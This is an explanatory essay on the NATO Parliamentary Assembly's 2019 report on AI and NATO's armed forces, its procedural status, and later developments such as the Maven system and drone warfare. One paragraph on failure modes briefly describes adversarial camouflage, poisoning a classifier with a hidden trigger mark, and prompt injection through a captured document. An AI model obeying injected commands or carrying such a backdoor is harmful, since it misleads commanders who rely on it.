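# The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's 2019 report on artificial intelligence and NATO's armed forces

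## What the report is and what authority it has

*Artificial Intelligence: Implications for NATO's Armed Forces* is a 2019 study of what artificial intelligence (AI) could mean for the militaries of NATO, the defence alliance of North American and European states. Matej Tonin, a Slovenian MP, drafted it for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from NATO countries. The Assembly's Science and Technology Committee adopted it in London on 13 October 2019. According to the Assembly's summary of Tonin's *Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), AI had moved from the laboratory to consumers in little over a decade, and almost all defence experts agreed that its military use could affect every sphere of warfare.

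The report does not bind NATO or any government. It also has less authority than the resolutions that the full Assembly votes on, though the two are easy to confuse.

### The Assembly and its committees

The Assembly dates from 1955 and is institutionally separate from NATO, according to the Canadian NATO Parliamentary Association's account of the London session. Member governments make NATO's decisions through their representatives in the North Atlantic Council, where the Assembly has no seat. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* (2021) give it the job of linking NATO's authorities with national parliaments, strengthening parliamentary oversight of defence and increasing public knowledge of the alliance. Members of a government cannot be delegates. Delegates speak on their own responsibility, and their statements do not bind their governments or parliaments.

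In 2019 the Assembly had 266 members from the 29 countries then in NATO (there are now 32). NATO calls its member countries Allies. Larger countries have more seats. The United States has 36 and Slovenia has three. Associate delegations from countries outside the alliance may speak and propose amendments but cannot vote.

Most of the detailed work happens in five committees, which hear experts, go on fact-finding visits and debate reports and resolutions. The Science and Technology Committee has 40 regular seats, seven of them American. Slovenia belongs to a group of small delegations that may sit on every committee but vote in only three or four. Each committee can propose sub-committees and elects their officers. A Standing Committee, on which every member country has one seat, must approve the proposals. One of the officers is the rapporteur, who drafts a report and defends it in debate.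 Tonin was rapporteur of the Sub-Committee on Technology Trends and Security, which in 2019 was studying how armed forces could turn new science into usable equipment. The sub-committee's abbreviation appears in the report's document number, 149 STCTTS 19 E rev. 1 fin.

Tonin led New Slovenia, a Christian democratic party, and had briefly been speaker of the Slovenian parliament in 2018. He was defence minister from March 2020 to June 2022, and so was one of the ministers responsible for NATO's defence policy when NATO released its first AI strategy on 22 October 2021. This does not establish that the strategy drew on the report he had drafted for the Assembly.

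### From California to London

The committee began looking at AI well before the report was drafted. From 15 to 19 October 2018, 19 of its members from 15 countries visited San Diego and Silicon Valley, led by Maria Martens of the Netherlands. They concluded that AI would be at the heart of most, if not all, future cutting-edge technology, civilian and military, according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Artificial intelligence central to all future defence capabilities* (2018). A US Navy research commander told them that anyone without AI in their research projects was probably behind. They also heard about a contract for AI-based maintenance of one type of armoured vehicle that saved the US Army around 23 million dollars a year. At Google they learned why the company had opted out of work with the Pentagon. Most of the speakers came from companies and military innovation offices, which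 had an interest in the technology's success.

Tonin presented his draft in Bratislava on 1 June 2019, at the Assembly's spring session. The German delegation's *Frühjahrstagung der deutschen Delegation in der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020) gives the fullest public account of the debate. Tonin told the committee that AI would reach every level and area of military activity. He named three basic problems: the need for more investment, the need to bring innovations into use faster, and the difficulty of recruiting and keeping specialists. He added that legal and ethical questions were of overriding importance. Members asked about autonomous weapons and personal data, and Tonin cited the European Union's data protection regulation as a model for handling the latter.

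Spring drafts are open to change. The Assembly's rules require rapporteurs to take members' remarks into account before the final version, but let them do so "in whatever form they deem appropriate".

The sub-committee then visited London and southern England in mid-June. According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Defence Innovation and Experimentation Vital to Maintain NATO's S&T Edge* (2019), fourteen members from ten countries spent four days on cyber security, AI and anti-submarine warfare. The three reports the committee was preparing that year covered the same subjects. Simon Cholerton, chief scientific adviser at the British defence ministry, told the visitors that defence no longer drove technological change outside a few niches, because private companies were now the main source of scientific innovation. Other hosts called for shorter development cycles and for trials of new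 equipment with its intended users.

Kevan Jones of the United Kingdom chaired the final debate in London on 13 October 2019. The Deutscher Bundestag's *65. Jahrestagung der deutschen Delegation in der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2020) records that French and Italian members asked about civilian innovation, law and ethics, and that the committee then adopted the report unanimously. Tonin had already argued in June for keeping the Allies' technological lead and bridging gaps between them, so the summer's revisions seem to have left his main argument in place.

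The unanimous vote on the AI report was a real but modest sign of agreement, since committees do sometimes reject reports. At the same session, the Economics and Security Committee voted down a report on economic sanctions by 16 votes to 15, according to the Deutscher Bundestag, and the rapporteur then withdrew the matching resolution. The Canadian NATO Parliamentary Association lists the sanctions report as adopted, but the Bundestag's account is more credible because it gives the vote count and because no resolution on sanctions appears among those the Assembly passed that week. The unanimity on AI may also reflect how little the report asked any government to give up.

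### Why a report is not a resolution

The committee adopted three reports in London but only one resolution, on cyber defence. Reports and resolutions follow different procedures under the Assembly's rules, which define "texts" as orders, declarations, recommendations, resolutions and opinions, but not reports. A draft resolution goes first to a committee and then to the plenary, where the whole Assembly votes on it. A committee may take note of a report, adopt it or reject it. If the committee adopts the report, the secretariat publishes it, and the rules do not call for any further vote.

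The plenary met the next day, 14 October, and passed recommendations on subjects ranging from nuclear deterrence to Afghanistan, as the NATO Parliamentary Assembly (2019) announced. The published collection contains six resolutions, numbered 454 to 459:

| Resolution | Subject |
|---|---|
| 454 | NATO's founding principles and values |
| 455 | Defence and deterrence after the end of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles |
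| 456 | Afghanistan |
| 457 | NATO's 70th anniversary |
| 458 | Security challenges from Africa |
| 459 | Cyber security, defence and deterrence |

None of them is about AI. The AI report never went to a plenary vote, and is more accurately described as the view of the Science and Technology Committee than as the view of the Assembly.

NATO does not appear to have to answer such a report. Under the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's rules, only a "recommendation", a text addressed to the North Atlantic Council, carries the expectation of a reply. The Standing Committee must also press for the implementation of recommendations and resolutions, but not of reports. However, Julie Lindhout, a past president of the NATO Association of Canada who followed the 2019 drafts closely, wrote in *Highlights From The NATO Parliamentary Assembly (NATO-PA) Spring Session* that final reports go to NATO's Secretary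 General for consideration and response.

In practice, the Secretary General answers each resolution in writing, according to Ruxandra Popa and Henrik Bliddal, the Assembly's two senior officials. Their account appears in the collection of resolutions published by the NATO Parliamentary Assembly (2020), and it lists the year's reports as a separate part of the Assembly's work. Bliddal had been director of the Science and Technology Committee until the end of 2019, so he was well placed to know what became of its reports. The reply that NATO (2020) sent in February 2020 fits their account, since it comments on the "policy recommendations" of 2019, a term the Assembly uses for its resolutions, and is arranged by resolution.

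The rules quoted here date from May 2021, and the Assembly was discussing amendments to its rules during the London session. But the recorded change concerned the removal of office-holders, and the Assembly handled reports and resolutions in 2019 as the later rules describe. NATO's Secretary General therefore replies to resolutions but does not have to reply to committee reports. Leona Alleslev, the Canadian member who drafted the committee's 2019 report on anti-submarine warfare, made a broader complaint in the Canadian parliament in 2018, saying that NATO had no real obligation to respond to the Assembly's reports and recommendations or to act on them (openparliament.ca, 2018).

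The report could influence policy only by persuasion. Members could take it home to parliaments that approve defence budgets and question ministers, and NATO officials could read it. The timing was favourable because there was little official policy to compete with. Steven Hill's *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (2020) described NATO's discussions of military AI as still at an early stage, with no agreed policy. NATO's 2021 AI strategy opened with the need to keep the alliance's technological edge, which had also been Tonin's concern, but this is weak evidence of influence because the concern was common in defence ministries by then.

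### Basic terms

Most of the progress in AI that drew military interest in 2019 came from **machine learning**, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. Suppose an army wants software that tells tanks from lorries in aerial photographs. Engineers collect thousands of correctly labelled photographs. A program with many adjustable numbers predicts the label of each one, and a training procedure measures the error and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the program should also do well on new photographs. Most such systems performed one narrow task and could fail badly when field conditions differed from the training data, for example in snow or against new camouflage. General-purpose language models existed only in early form.

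**Automation** means that a machine follows steps people have fixed in advance, so its response to a given input is largely predictable. **Autonomy** means that it chooses how to pursue a goal, within limits people have set, in situations they have not scripted. A vehicle that follows a buried cable is automated, while one that finds its own way across unfamiliar ground has some autonomy. The difference is one of degree. Autonomy does not require machine learning, and a machine-learning system may have no autonomy.

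If the tank classifier only marked photographs for an analyst, it would be **decision support**, meaning software that sorts or analyses information and proposes options to a human who decides. A **robotic autonomous system** is an uncrewed vehicle or machine, armed or unarmed, that carries out some tasks without continuous human direction.

Under the usual working definition, a **lethal autonomous weapons system** (LAWS) is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. States dispute the wording, which affects whether any such weapons already exist. Some ship-mounted guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles arguably meet the working definition, although Tonin said in Bratislava that no lethal weapons operating without human control existed yet.

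The main forum for this dispute has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols that restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a few objecting states can hold up an agreement.

### Structure and main takeaways

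Tonin examines AI's effect on information and decision support and on robotic autonomous systems. He then discusses technical and non-technical challenges, including the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and some possible strategic consequences. He also surveys military AI efforts in Europe and North America. The report has two main takeaways. First, the Allies that lead in defence innovation must keep their lead by investing in research and development on military AI. Second, the gap in defence AI between Allies must stay small enough to bridge through interoperability, the ability of their forces and systems to work together.

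## The military uses of AI that the report describes

Tonin divides military AI into decision support and robotic autonomous systems. In 2024 the full NATO Parliamentary Assembly passed Resolution 495, *Harnessing opportunities of the responsible use of artificial intelligence*, which still gives these two uses as examples of how AI will change warfare and adds changes to the roles of soldiers. In practice the two uses overlap, since a drone that navigates by itself may also be collecting the pictures that an analyst's software sorts.

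### Information and decision support

Satellites, drones, radars and radio receivers collect military data. Analysts work out what the data show, planning staff use the analysis to draw up options, and a commander chooses one. Tonin told the committee in June 2019 that AI would greatly speed up analysis and improve decision-making, according to the Deutscher Bundestag.

Berger (2021), in *The Alliance in the loop*, takes both headings from the report and adds detail to them without separating the committee's points from his own. At the data stage, software can pick out objects of interest and faint "weak signals" that a tired analyst would miss. At the planning stage, it can suggest likely options and the possible effects of each. Berger also expects AI to allow quicker reactions to hypersonic weapons and cyberattacks, which leave people very little time to respond.

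The tank classifier described earlier could save analysts time, but it would also make mistakes. Suppose a drone brings back 10,000 photographs of vehicles, of which 100 show tanks. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each needs almost 28 hours. Now suppose the software recognises 90% of the tanks and wrongly marks 2% of the other vehicles. It marks 90 tanks and 198 other vehicles, so the analyst has 288 photographs to check and finishes in 48 minutes. But fewer than a third of the marked vehicles are tanks, despite the seemingly low error rate, because other vehicles far outnumber tanks. The analyst also never sees the ten tanks that the software missed.

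The error matters more in later stages. If the staff skip the check to save time, the planning software receives 288 tanks where there are 100, and may propose a response to an armoured force that does not exist. The commander then sees a short list of options, with nothing to show that lorries were counted as tanks. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion when they are busy, which psychologists call automation bias. Much of the time that AI saves therefore has to go back into checking, at least until the staff know how often the system is wrong.

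### How these systems fail

The Assembly's summary of Tonin's report does not list the technical challenges the report discusses, but by 2019 engineers knew of several serious weaknesses in machine learning. These affect robots as much as analysts' software.

A program trained on poor data can learn the wrong cues, because it learns whatever reduces its errors on the training examples. If most of the tank photographs come from one training ground, the colour of the soil may predict the label as well as the shape of the vehicle does. Tests will not reveal the problem if the test photographs come from the same place. Armed forces are especially exposed to this problem because they have few pictures of an opponent's newest equipment and even fewer from combat.

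**Unfamiliar conditions.** A simple classifier has to assign every picture to one of its categories, even a picture unlike any it was trained on. It may also give that picture a high confidence score, because the score compares the available categories and does not measure how unusual the picture is. Suppose snow cuts the share of tanks recognised to 50% and raises the false alarm rate to 5%. The software now marks 50 tanks and 495 other vehicles as tanks, so about one mark in eleven is correct, and the analyst may get no warning that accuracy has fallen.

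An opponent can deliberately deceive a model that identifies tanks in images. With a copy of the model, or a similar one, the opponent can calculate which small changes to an image lower the "tank" score most, and print the pattern on camouflage netting. Someone with access to the training data can do more lasting damage by adding pictures of tanks that carry a certain painted mark and are labelled as lorries. The finished model then works normally until the mark appears. Language models have made another kind of deception possible since 2019. A captured document can contain a sentence worded as a command, and the model may carry it out because its instructions and the material it is analysing both reach it as text.

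Nobody can explain the classifier's answer, because it comes from millions of small calculations, none of which stands for "gun barrel" or "tracks". Engineers can highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the score, but this doesn't show why those parts mattered. A language model can generate reasons for its answer, but they may not match the calculation that produced it. An officer who doubts a result therefore has little reasoning to check, and may have to either trust it or redo the work by hand.

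The usual remedy is to keep people involved. Berger proposes a flexible division of labour, in which machines do more when soldiers are overloaded and people take work back when a situation falls outside the machines' training. This is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing when to switch. A surprise attack would probably overload the staff and fall outside the software's training at the same time.

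NATO's own military literature now treats these problems as a matter for commanders as well as engineers. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) in Kalkar, Germany, has sent an AI handbook to all NATO commands. According to the JAPCC's summary, the handbook covers how AI decision support can fail and presents AI as a tool that does not replace human judgement. It also describes today's military systems as overwhelmingly "narrow", meaning built for single tasks such as image recognition or translation. That description fits the tank classifier well but NATO's largest recent purchase less so.

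### The Maven Smart System

On 25 March 2025 NATO completed the purchase of the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NCIA is the NATO agency that buys and runs the alliance's communications and information systems. NATO bought the system for Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts the alliance's military operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO exercises from Stavanger, Norway, calls Maven the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting.

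Maven combines satellite imagery, intelligence and other sources, analyses them, displays the results to commanders and proposes solutions, according to AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025), which relays a *Financial Times* report. It uses large language models and generative AI alongside older kinds of machine learning. NATO therefore went on to buy the kind of decision support Tonin had described, although the language models central to the 2025 product barely existed when the committee voted.

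NATO also acquired Maven faster than the 2019 debate would have suggested. Tonin had named slow adoption as one of the three basic problems. DefenseScoop reported that the purchase took only six months from setting out the requirement, and that NATO called the contract one of the quickest in its history. But NATO was buying a version of an existing product, which is much easier than developing a new one, so this contract does not show that the alliance has solved its procurement problem.

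Getting people to use the system has taken longer. The Joint Warfare Centre trained selected staff on Maven in August 2025, five months after the purchase, so that it could use the system in exercises. Maven was already in place at SHAPE and at the joint command in Brunssum in the Netherlands when Janes, a defence publisher, quoted Vice Admiral Morley as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." He also urged care over how data went in and came out. By late 2026 NATO had a Task Force Maven under Colonel Arnel David. Forces News published an interview with him titled *Melting the frozen middle*. The "frozen middle" is a management phrase for the middle ranks of an organisation, where change tends to stall.

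There are still signs of operational use. In July 2026, BlackSeaNews' *НАТО включає штучний інтелект Palantir для моніторингу російських військ*, a Ukrainian report based on reporting by *The Times*, described NATO as introducing Maven on its eastern flank to analyse intelligence and track Russian troop movements. Maven is not the only system of its kind in the alliance. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reported that the French army had developed its own language model for staff officers, named Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff.

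Tonin's expectation of faster analysis looks sound for now, but the expected improvement in decisions is unproven. AIN relays a claim that Maven lets 20 to 50 soldiers analyse battlefield data that would otherwise occupy hundreds or even thousands. If the figure is right, the expectation of speed has been easily met. But the figure covers only staffing, and a small team can reach wrong conclusions quickly. To judge the quality of decisions, NATO would have to compare headquarters with and without the system on the same problems and record the errors of each. It could do this at the Stavanger exercises.

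### Robotic autonomous systems

People on the ground fly a remotely controlled aircraft, watch its cameras and decide where it goes next. AI can take over these tasks separately. One program keeps the machine stable and clear of obstacles. Another works out its position, which matters when an opponent jams satellite navigation. Others recognise objects or divide a search area among several machines. A vehicle may therefore have a great deal of autonomy in navigation but none in the use of weapons.

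According to Berger, such machines reduce mistakes caused by mental overload, free soldiers for more demanding work and keep them out of dangerous places. Tonin told the committee in Bratislava that military robots "will have profound effects" and could force NATO countries to restructure their forces and change their operational concepts (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, *NATO PA Weighs 5G, AI, Cyber Impact on Security, Societies*, 2019). He added that they could even affect the overall military balance.

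The published accounts of the debate include little of the reasoning behind these conclusions, but it is easy to reconstruct. Armed forces build their units, training and careers around crews. If one person can supervise ten machines, a force needs fewer pilots and drivers and more technicians, programmers and supervisors. Tactics change too, because commanders can send an uncrewed machine on missions for which they would not risk a crew.

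The military balance could also shift. The need for trained crews and expensive aircraft or ships has long limited how much force a state can send into battle. Cheap machines loosen that limit for all states, including those that could never match NATO's air forces. The alliance might therefore gain from the technology and still lose some of its relative advantage.

Few people at the London session expected navies to adopt uncrewed systems quickly. Tonin asked whether navies would be as reluctant about them as armed forces had been about the Predator drone around 2006. James Henry Bergeron, political adviser at NATO's maritime command, answered that uncrewed underwater systems were harder to develop, and later said they were about ten years from entering service, according to the Bundestag. That would be roughly 2029. Trials have grown large. In September 2026 Portugal completed an exercise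 with 300 uncrewed systems, more than 3,700 participants and representatives of 36 navies, according to NATO (2026). Those figures do not separate underwater craft from other kinds, and a trial is not routine service, so the exercise does not settle whether Bergeron's forecast is right.

### Resolution 503 on uncrewed warfare

The Assembly returned to the subject in Ljubljana on 13 October 2025, six years to the day after the committee adopted Tonin's report. This time there was a resolution as well as a report, both drafted by Sven Clement of Luxembourg. In 2019 the committee had elected Clement vice-chair of the sub-committee on technology trends, with Tonin as chair. According to the Bundestag, the committee adopted Clement's report unanimously and, after some amendments, the resolution too.

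Resolution 503, in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2025* (2025), opens by stating that uncrewed systems "are transforming armed conflict". Tonin had said in 2019 that they would have profound effects, and this part of the forecast held, mainly because of the war in Ukraine. The Assembly praised Ukraine for letting soldiers order the equipment they need through an online marketplace, and for moving purchasing decisions down to units at the front.

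The record on restructuring is mixed. The Assembly urged governments to write joint standards for combining uncrewed systems with older equipment and to include these systems in all Allied exercises. It also asked for structures that could keep up with rapid rounds of measures and countermeasures, in which soldiers deal directly with manufacturers and 3D printers make parts close to the front. These changes would affect how forces buy, train and fight, much as Tonin expected. But the Assembly was still asking for them in 2025, which suggests that the Allies had not yet made them on the scale it wanted. It also stressed that uncrewed systems "complement, rather than replace, crewed systems", which is more cautious than calling for a wholesale redesign of armed forces.

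The cost of defence is the strongest support for Tonin's remark about the military balance. In Resolution 503 the Assembly compared drone attacks to a financial and industrial "denial-of-service attack", a computing term for flooding a system with more requests than it can handle. Suppose a drone costs 20,000 dollars and the missile that destroys it costs a million. Shooting down a hundred drones would then cost the defender 100 million dollars, while the drones would cost the attacker only two million. The defender may also run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. According to the Bundestag, Bergeron described the same asymmetry when speaking to the committee again in October 2025, and called for cheaper countermeasures, some of them using AI.

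However, none of this depends much on AI. Resolution 503 does not mention AI, and it mentions autonomy only when referring to the priorities of DIANA, NATO's programme for defence start-ups. AI may have been left out partly because Resolution 495 had dealt with it a year earlier. Still, the effects that the Assembly singled out in 2025 came from drones being cheap, numerous and quick to produce, and drones steered by people can be all of these. Tonin was right that military robots are important, but he seems to have tied their importance too closely to AI. Jamming may yet make AI more important, since a drone that can finish its task without a radio link is much harder to stop.

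### Strategic effects

Tonin presented some of these effects as more likely than others. According to the Assembly's account of the June debate, he treated the profound effects of robots as certain, but said that restructuring "could" follow and that a change in the military balance "could even" follow. The German minutes are less careful and present the realignment of forces as a consequence of AI, without qualification. The summary of the final report refers to "potential" strategic implications, which suggests that the October text kept Tonin's caution.

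The effect of AI on crises is among the least certain. According to the Bundestag, Philippe Michel-Kleisbauer, a French member, suggested in London that AI might create new room for manoeuvre in a crisis. Berger warns that automation could instead speed up escalation, because machines do not understand the context of what they detect, and that competition for advantage could become an arms race that affects deterrence.

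Both could be right, depending on how governments use the time they gain. If software gives leaders a clear picture an hour earlier, they can use the hour to check it and talk to the other side, or they can strike sooner. If each side expects the other to strike sooner, neither gains the extra hour, and both have less time to catch a mistake such as the 198 lorries. Neither Maven nor the drone war in Ukraine settles this, because neither shows how nuclear-armed alliances would behave in a direct confrontation.

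Analysts were still using scenarios in 2026, when a report from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, set out several possible futures for NATO. In one, called "guarded opportunism", military AI has transformative effects but brings no fundamentally new kinds of risk, and good cyber security and reliable power supplies keep the problems manageable. The main danger is hostile activity below the threshold of armed conflict. Bergeron described something similar in October 2025, according to Bundestag minutes, when he told the committee that Russian hybrid operations, including drone swarms and AI-supported systems, were already adding to the pressure on NATO to innovate.

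## The survey of national programmes and the case for investment

The case for investment starts from a comparison of what countries were doing. Tonin included a "Euro-Atlantic snapshot" of military AI efforts to illustrate how armed forces were taking up the technology. The country-by-country account below uses national documents and independent overviews to describe the background to that snapshot, rather than Tonin's own survey.

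### The leading countries in 2019

The United States had by far the largest programme. In 2018 it set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate AI work and develop military applications, and in February 2019 the Department of Defense published its first AI strategy. The department's unclassified spending on AI rose from just over $600 million in 2016 to about $1.8 billion in 2024, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), which counted more than 685 active projects.

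Much of the American work was decision support, as Tonin used the term. EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, described experiments in combining large volumes of satellite imagery into a single picture of events. It also described three Air Force programmes that modelled alternative scenarios for decision-makers. Another project monitored special forces helicopters so that mechanics could service them before something broke.

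France had a smaller but clearly military plan. The armed forces ministry presented an AI strategy in April 2019, and its *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019) followed in September, a month before the committee voted in London. The ministry argued that French forces would miss a major technological shift and lose their operational superiority if they stayed out of AI. It planned to invest 100 million euros a year from 2019 to 2025, according to SD Québec's *L’intelligence artificielle, une révolution technologique pour la défense* (2020), which relays an article in the magazine *L'Usine Nouvelle*. One aim was "collaborative combat", in which a Rafale fighter would exchange information and work with drones to get past enemy defences.

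The French sum was less than a fifth of what the Pentagon had spent in 2016. But France's whole defence budget was less than a tenth of the American one, so France was arguably making the greater effort for its size.

The British defence ministry opened an AI laboratory in 2018 at Dstl, its research agency, but did not publish a defence AI strategy until June 2022. Germany's national strategy of November 2018, "AI Made in Germany", dealt with research and industry and barely covered the armed forces. Canada had funded civilian AI research under a national strategy since 2017 but had not published a military one.

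In December 2019 *Not smart enough*, a paper from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), compared Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Its subtitle refers to "the poverty of European military thinking on artificial intelligence". ECFR also warned against treating AI as a single, standalone capability. This is a good reason to be careful with rankings, since an Ally can be good at sorting images and have no autonomous vehicles.

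Information on the smaller Allies was thinner. Slijper, Beck and Kayser (2019), in *State of Artificial Intelligence*, examined seven countries for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, of which only the United States, the United Kingdom and France were in NATO. PAX was concerned about autonomous weapons, so its selection of countries is not a ranking of military AI as a whole. Gray and Ertan (2021), in *AI Strategies and Deployment*, later surveyed NATO's members for the cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), and NATO CCDCOE's *AI Strategies and Deployment Appendix A* (2021) contains the country profiles. NATO accredits the centre, but its member countries staff and finance it and it sits outside NATO's command structure, so the survey was not an official audit of each Ally's capabilities.

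The European Union was doing little to fill the gaps. *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* notes that the EU's February 2020 white paper on AI left out military uses. However, a discussion paper from Finland's 2019 EU presidency had stressed cooperation with partners, including NATO.

### NATO's research bodies, China and Russia

NATO's research effort was modest beside the American one. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, Pavel Zuna, who ran the office that coordinates joint projects for NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), told the committee in June 2019 that NATO spent 500 million dollars on research and technology. The Pentagon had spent more than that on unclassified AI alone three years earlier. Tonin remarked that a quarter of NATO's research budget went to information technology and asked which projects it paid for. Zuna replied that, as head of a coordinating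 office, he could not say. If the two figures describe the same budget, NATO was spending about 125 million dollars on information technology, and AI would have been only part of that.

Zuna listed the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and France among the most active participants, so the countries with strong research at home were also shaping NATO's joint research. Jointly funded projects helped the other Allies because all the countries that fund a project hold its patents, but joining one takes money and researchers.

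Tonin raised the subject again in London, asking NATO's chief scientist, Bryan Wells, how important AI was at the STO. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, Wells stressed the strategic importance of AI and big data, but said that each country's investment depended heavily on the results it expected. Catherine Warner, who directed NATO's maritime research centre in La Spezia, told the same meeting that the centre's programme included AI and deep learning. NATO paid for 70% of the centre's work, member countries for 25% and the EU for about 5%.

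Tonin called China's military AI efforts worrying and argued that the Allies must therefore invest more in AI research. The next day Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, told the plenary that China would be the largest developer of AI by 2030. China's government had set a similar goal in a 2017 national plan. These statements are good evidence of Chinese ambition, but they reveal little about what Chinese forces could do with AI in 2019.

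Helena Legarda of the Mercator Institute for China Studies had told the committee in June that Beijing had mobilised state institutions, companies and the population behind its technological aims. She thought a similar approach would fail in Europe and the United States, where employees and the public would resist it. Consistent with that view, Tonin said in London that Allied governments had a particular responsibility to explain to their populations why AI mattered.

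Russia played a smaller part in the argument. President Vladimir Putin approved a national AI strategy on 10 October 2019, three days before the committee's vote, but Russia's technology industry was far weaker than China's. In the Bundestag's minutes of the two debates, China is the only country Tonin cites as a reason to spend more.

### The three obstacles

The investment that Tonin called for in June has to cover much more than software. Armed forces must collect and label their own data, because no company has a commercial reason to gather military data such as photographs of camouflaged tanks in snow. They also need secure computers, test ranges and people to maintain the systems once they are in use. Leona Alleslev, by then the committee's rapporteur on defence innovation, blamed the Allies' shrinking technological lead partly on reduced funding, according to the NATO Parliamentary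 Assembly's *NATO Parliamentarians Highlight Need to Speed Up Defence Innovation* (2020).

More money does not guarantee better armed forces. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a study based on interviews with officials, cites research by the political scientist Kendrick Kuo on cases where military innovation harmed combat effectiveness. An army takes that risk if it scraps proven equipment to pay for software that has not yet worked in the field.

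What Tonin meant by the obstacle of slow uptake is less clear. According to the German minutes, he wanted a push for innovation to apply AI faster "in the commercial sector". But companies were already applying AI faster than armies, so he more likely meant that armed forces were slow to take up AI from the commercial sector, which is what the committee had heard from its hosts in California and England.

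The usual way of buying military equipment explains much of the delay. Staff specify what the equipment must do, parliament or the finance ministry approves the money, companies bid, and the winner builds and tests the product. This suits a frigate that will serve for thirty years. But if an army had written its requirements for text-analysis software in 2019, signed a contract in 2021 and received the product in 2024, the software might have met every requirement and still been worse than the language models its users had on their phones. Some of the delay is worthwhile, because open bidding limits corruption and testing keeps unsafe equipment out of service.

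The full NATO Parliamentary Assembly took up this problem a year later in Resolution 465, *Defence innovation* (2020). It described a race to adopt technology that might be won by "those with the most agile organisations" rather than those with the best technology. The resolution was about innovation in general, but it gave one part of Tonin's argument the plenary vote that his own report never had.

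The shortage of specialists may be the hardest of the three problems to solve. Technology companies pay far more than armed forces do, and security clearance requirements rule out many foreign candidates. Officers who learn the subject often move to a new post after two or three years. Some engineers also object to military work, as the committee had learned at Google. The shortage makes the other two problems worse, because a ministry without its own experts cannot easily judge whether a product works as well as its demonstration suggests, so it either buys slowly or wastes money.

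### The two recommendations

Tonin wanted the leading Allies to keep their lead by investing, but he also wanted the gap between Allies to stay small enough for interoperability to bridge. In June he told the committee that the Allies must use interoperability to bridge any gaps, but in October he said that the existing gap must not deepen, so that interoperability remained possible. The published recommendation combines these two points, saying that interoperability can bridge a gap only up to a certain size. The Assembly's summary does not specify that size.

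Investing to stay ahead of China can widen the gap between Allies. Suppose one Ally spends 600 million a year on military AI and another spends 100 million, and both triple their budgets. The ratio is still six to one, but the difference has grown from 500 million to 1.5 billion, and the richer Ally can now afford whole categories of equipment that the other cannot. If leading Allies held back to let others catch up, however, they would lose ground to China, which is what Tonin wanted investment to prevent.

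Spending is only a rough guide to capability, though, so the conflict is less severe than it appears from the arithmetic. Because software costs little to copy, a leading Ally could narrow the gap by training an expensive model and giving it to the other 31. But a model can reveal what intelligence its owner holds, a supplier's licence may forbid sharing, and governments may prefer to sell the model.

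Interoperability is therefore only a partial answer. Common data formats let one Ally's system read another's messages, and shared definitions ensure that "probable tank" means the same thing to both. But an Ally without comparable software has little means of checking the results it receives, so it depends on the judgement of the Ally that sent them.

### When two Allies' models disagree

In May 2026 NATO's Major General Paul Lynch described a harder case, in which two Allies' AI models give a commander contradictory intelligence. Both Allies have capable systems and both messages are readable, so the usual interoperability tests would not detect the problem.

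The commander still has a problem, as an invented example shows. Russian troops are moving near the border. Ally A's model classifies the movement as preparation for an attack, based on satellite images, while Ally B's model classifies it as an exercise, based on radio traffic. Suppose that out of 1,000 such movements, 100 are real preparations and 900 are exercises. A's model flags 90% of real preparations, but also 20% of exercises. B's model correctly identifies 95% of exercises, but also mistakes 40% of real preparations for exercises.

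The two models would disagree in this way over 36 of the real preparations and 171 of the exercises, so the chance that an attack is coming is about 17%. If A's model raised false alarms for only 5% of exercises, the 171 would fall to about 43 and the chance of an attack would rise to about 46%. The commander receives the same two messages in both cases, but a 17% chance would probably justify watching more closely, while a 46% chance might justify moving troops.

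To interpret the messages, the commander needs to know each model's error rates, which Allies may keep secret because they reveal what their sensors can and cannot detect. The calculation also assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently. If both had used the same misleading report, the commander should give their answers less weight. A common message format would not solve either problem, so the Allies would have to test their models on shared examples, disclose the results and record the sources used for each answer.

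### NATO's AI strategies of 2021 and 2024

NATO's first AI strategy, published in October 2021, took up both of Tonin's concerns. According to *NATO's AI Push and Military Implications*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, one of the strategy's aims was to speed up the adoption of AI for military systems. The strategy set out six principles of responsible use and treated faster adoption and better interoperability as goals that support each other. It did not explain what should happen when a leading Ally moves faster than the others can follow.

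The revised strategy of July 2024 goes further towards an answer. NATO wants, among other outcomes, "growing interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance" and an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI, which would use the test centres affiliated with DIANA. Shared testing is the more promising of the two. If A's and B's models had gone through the same trials, the commander in the example could have known their error rates. Shared testing would also help smaller Allies, which could use the results without building their own laboratories.

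"Growing" interoperability is a weak goal because it has no target level or deadline. NATO could meet it by connecting two more systems. NATO also has no power over national research budgets. It can serve as a platform for Allies to exchange information, but it cannot make the leading countries share their models or the others buy any.

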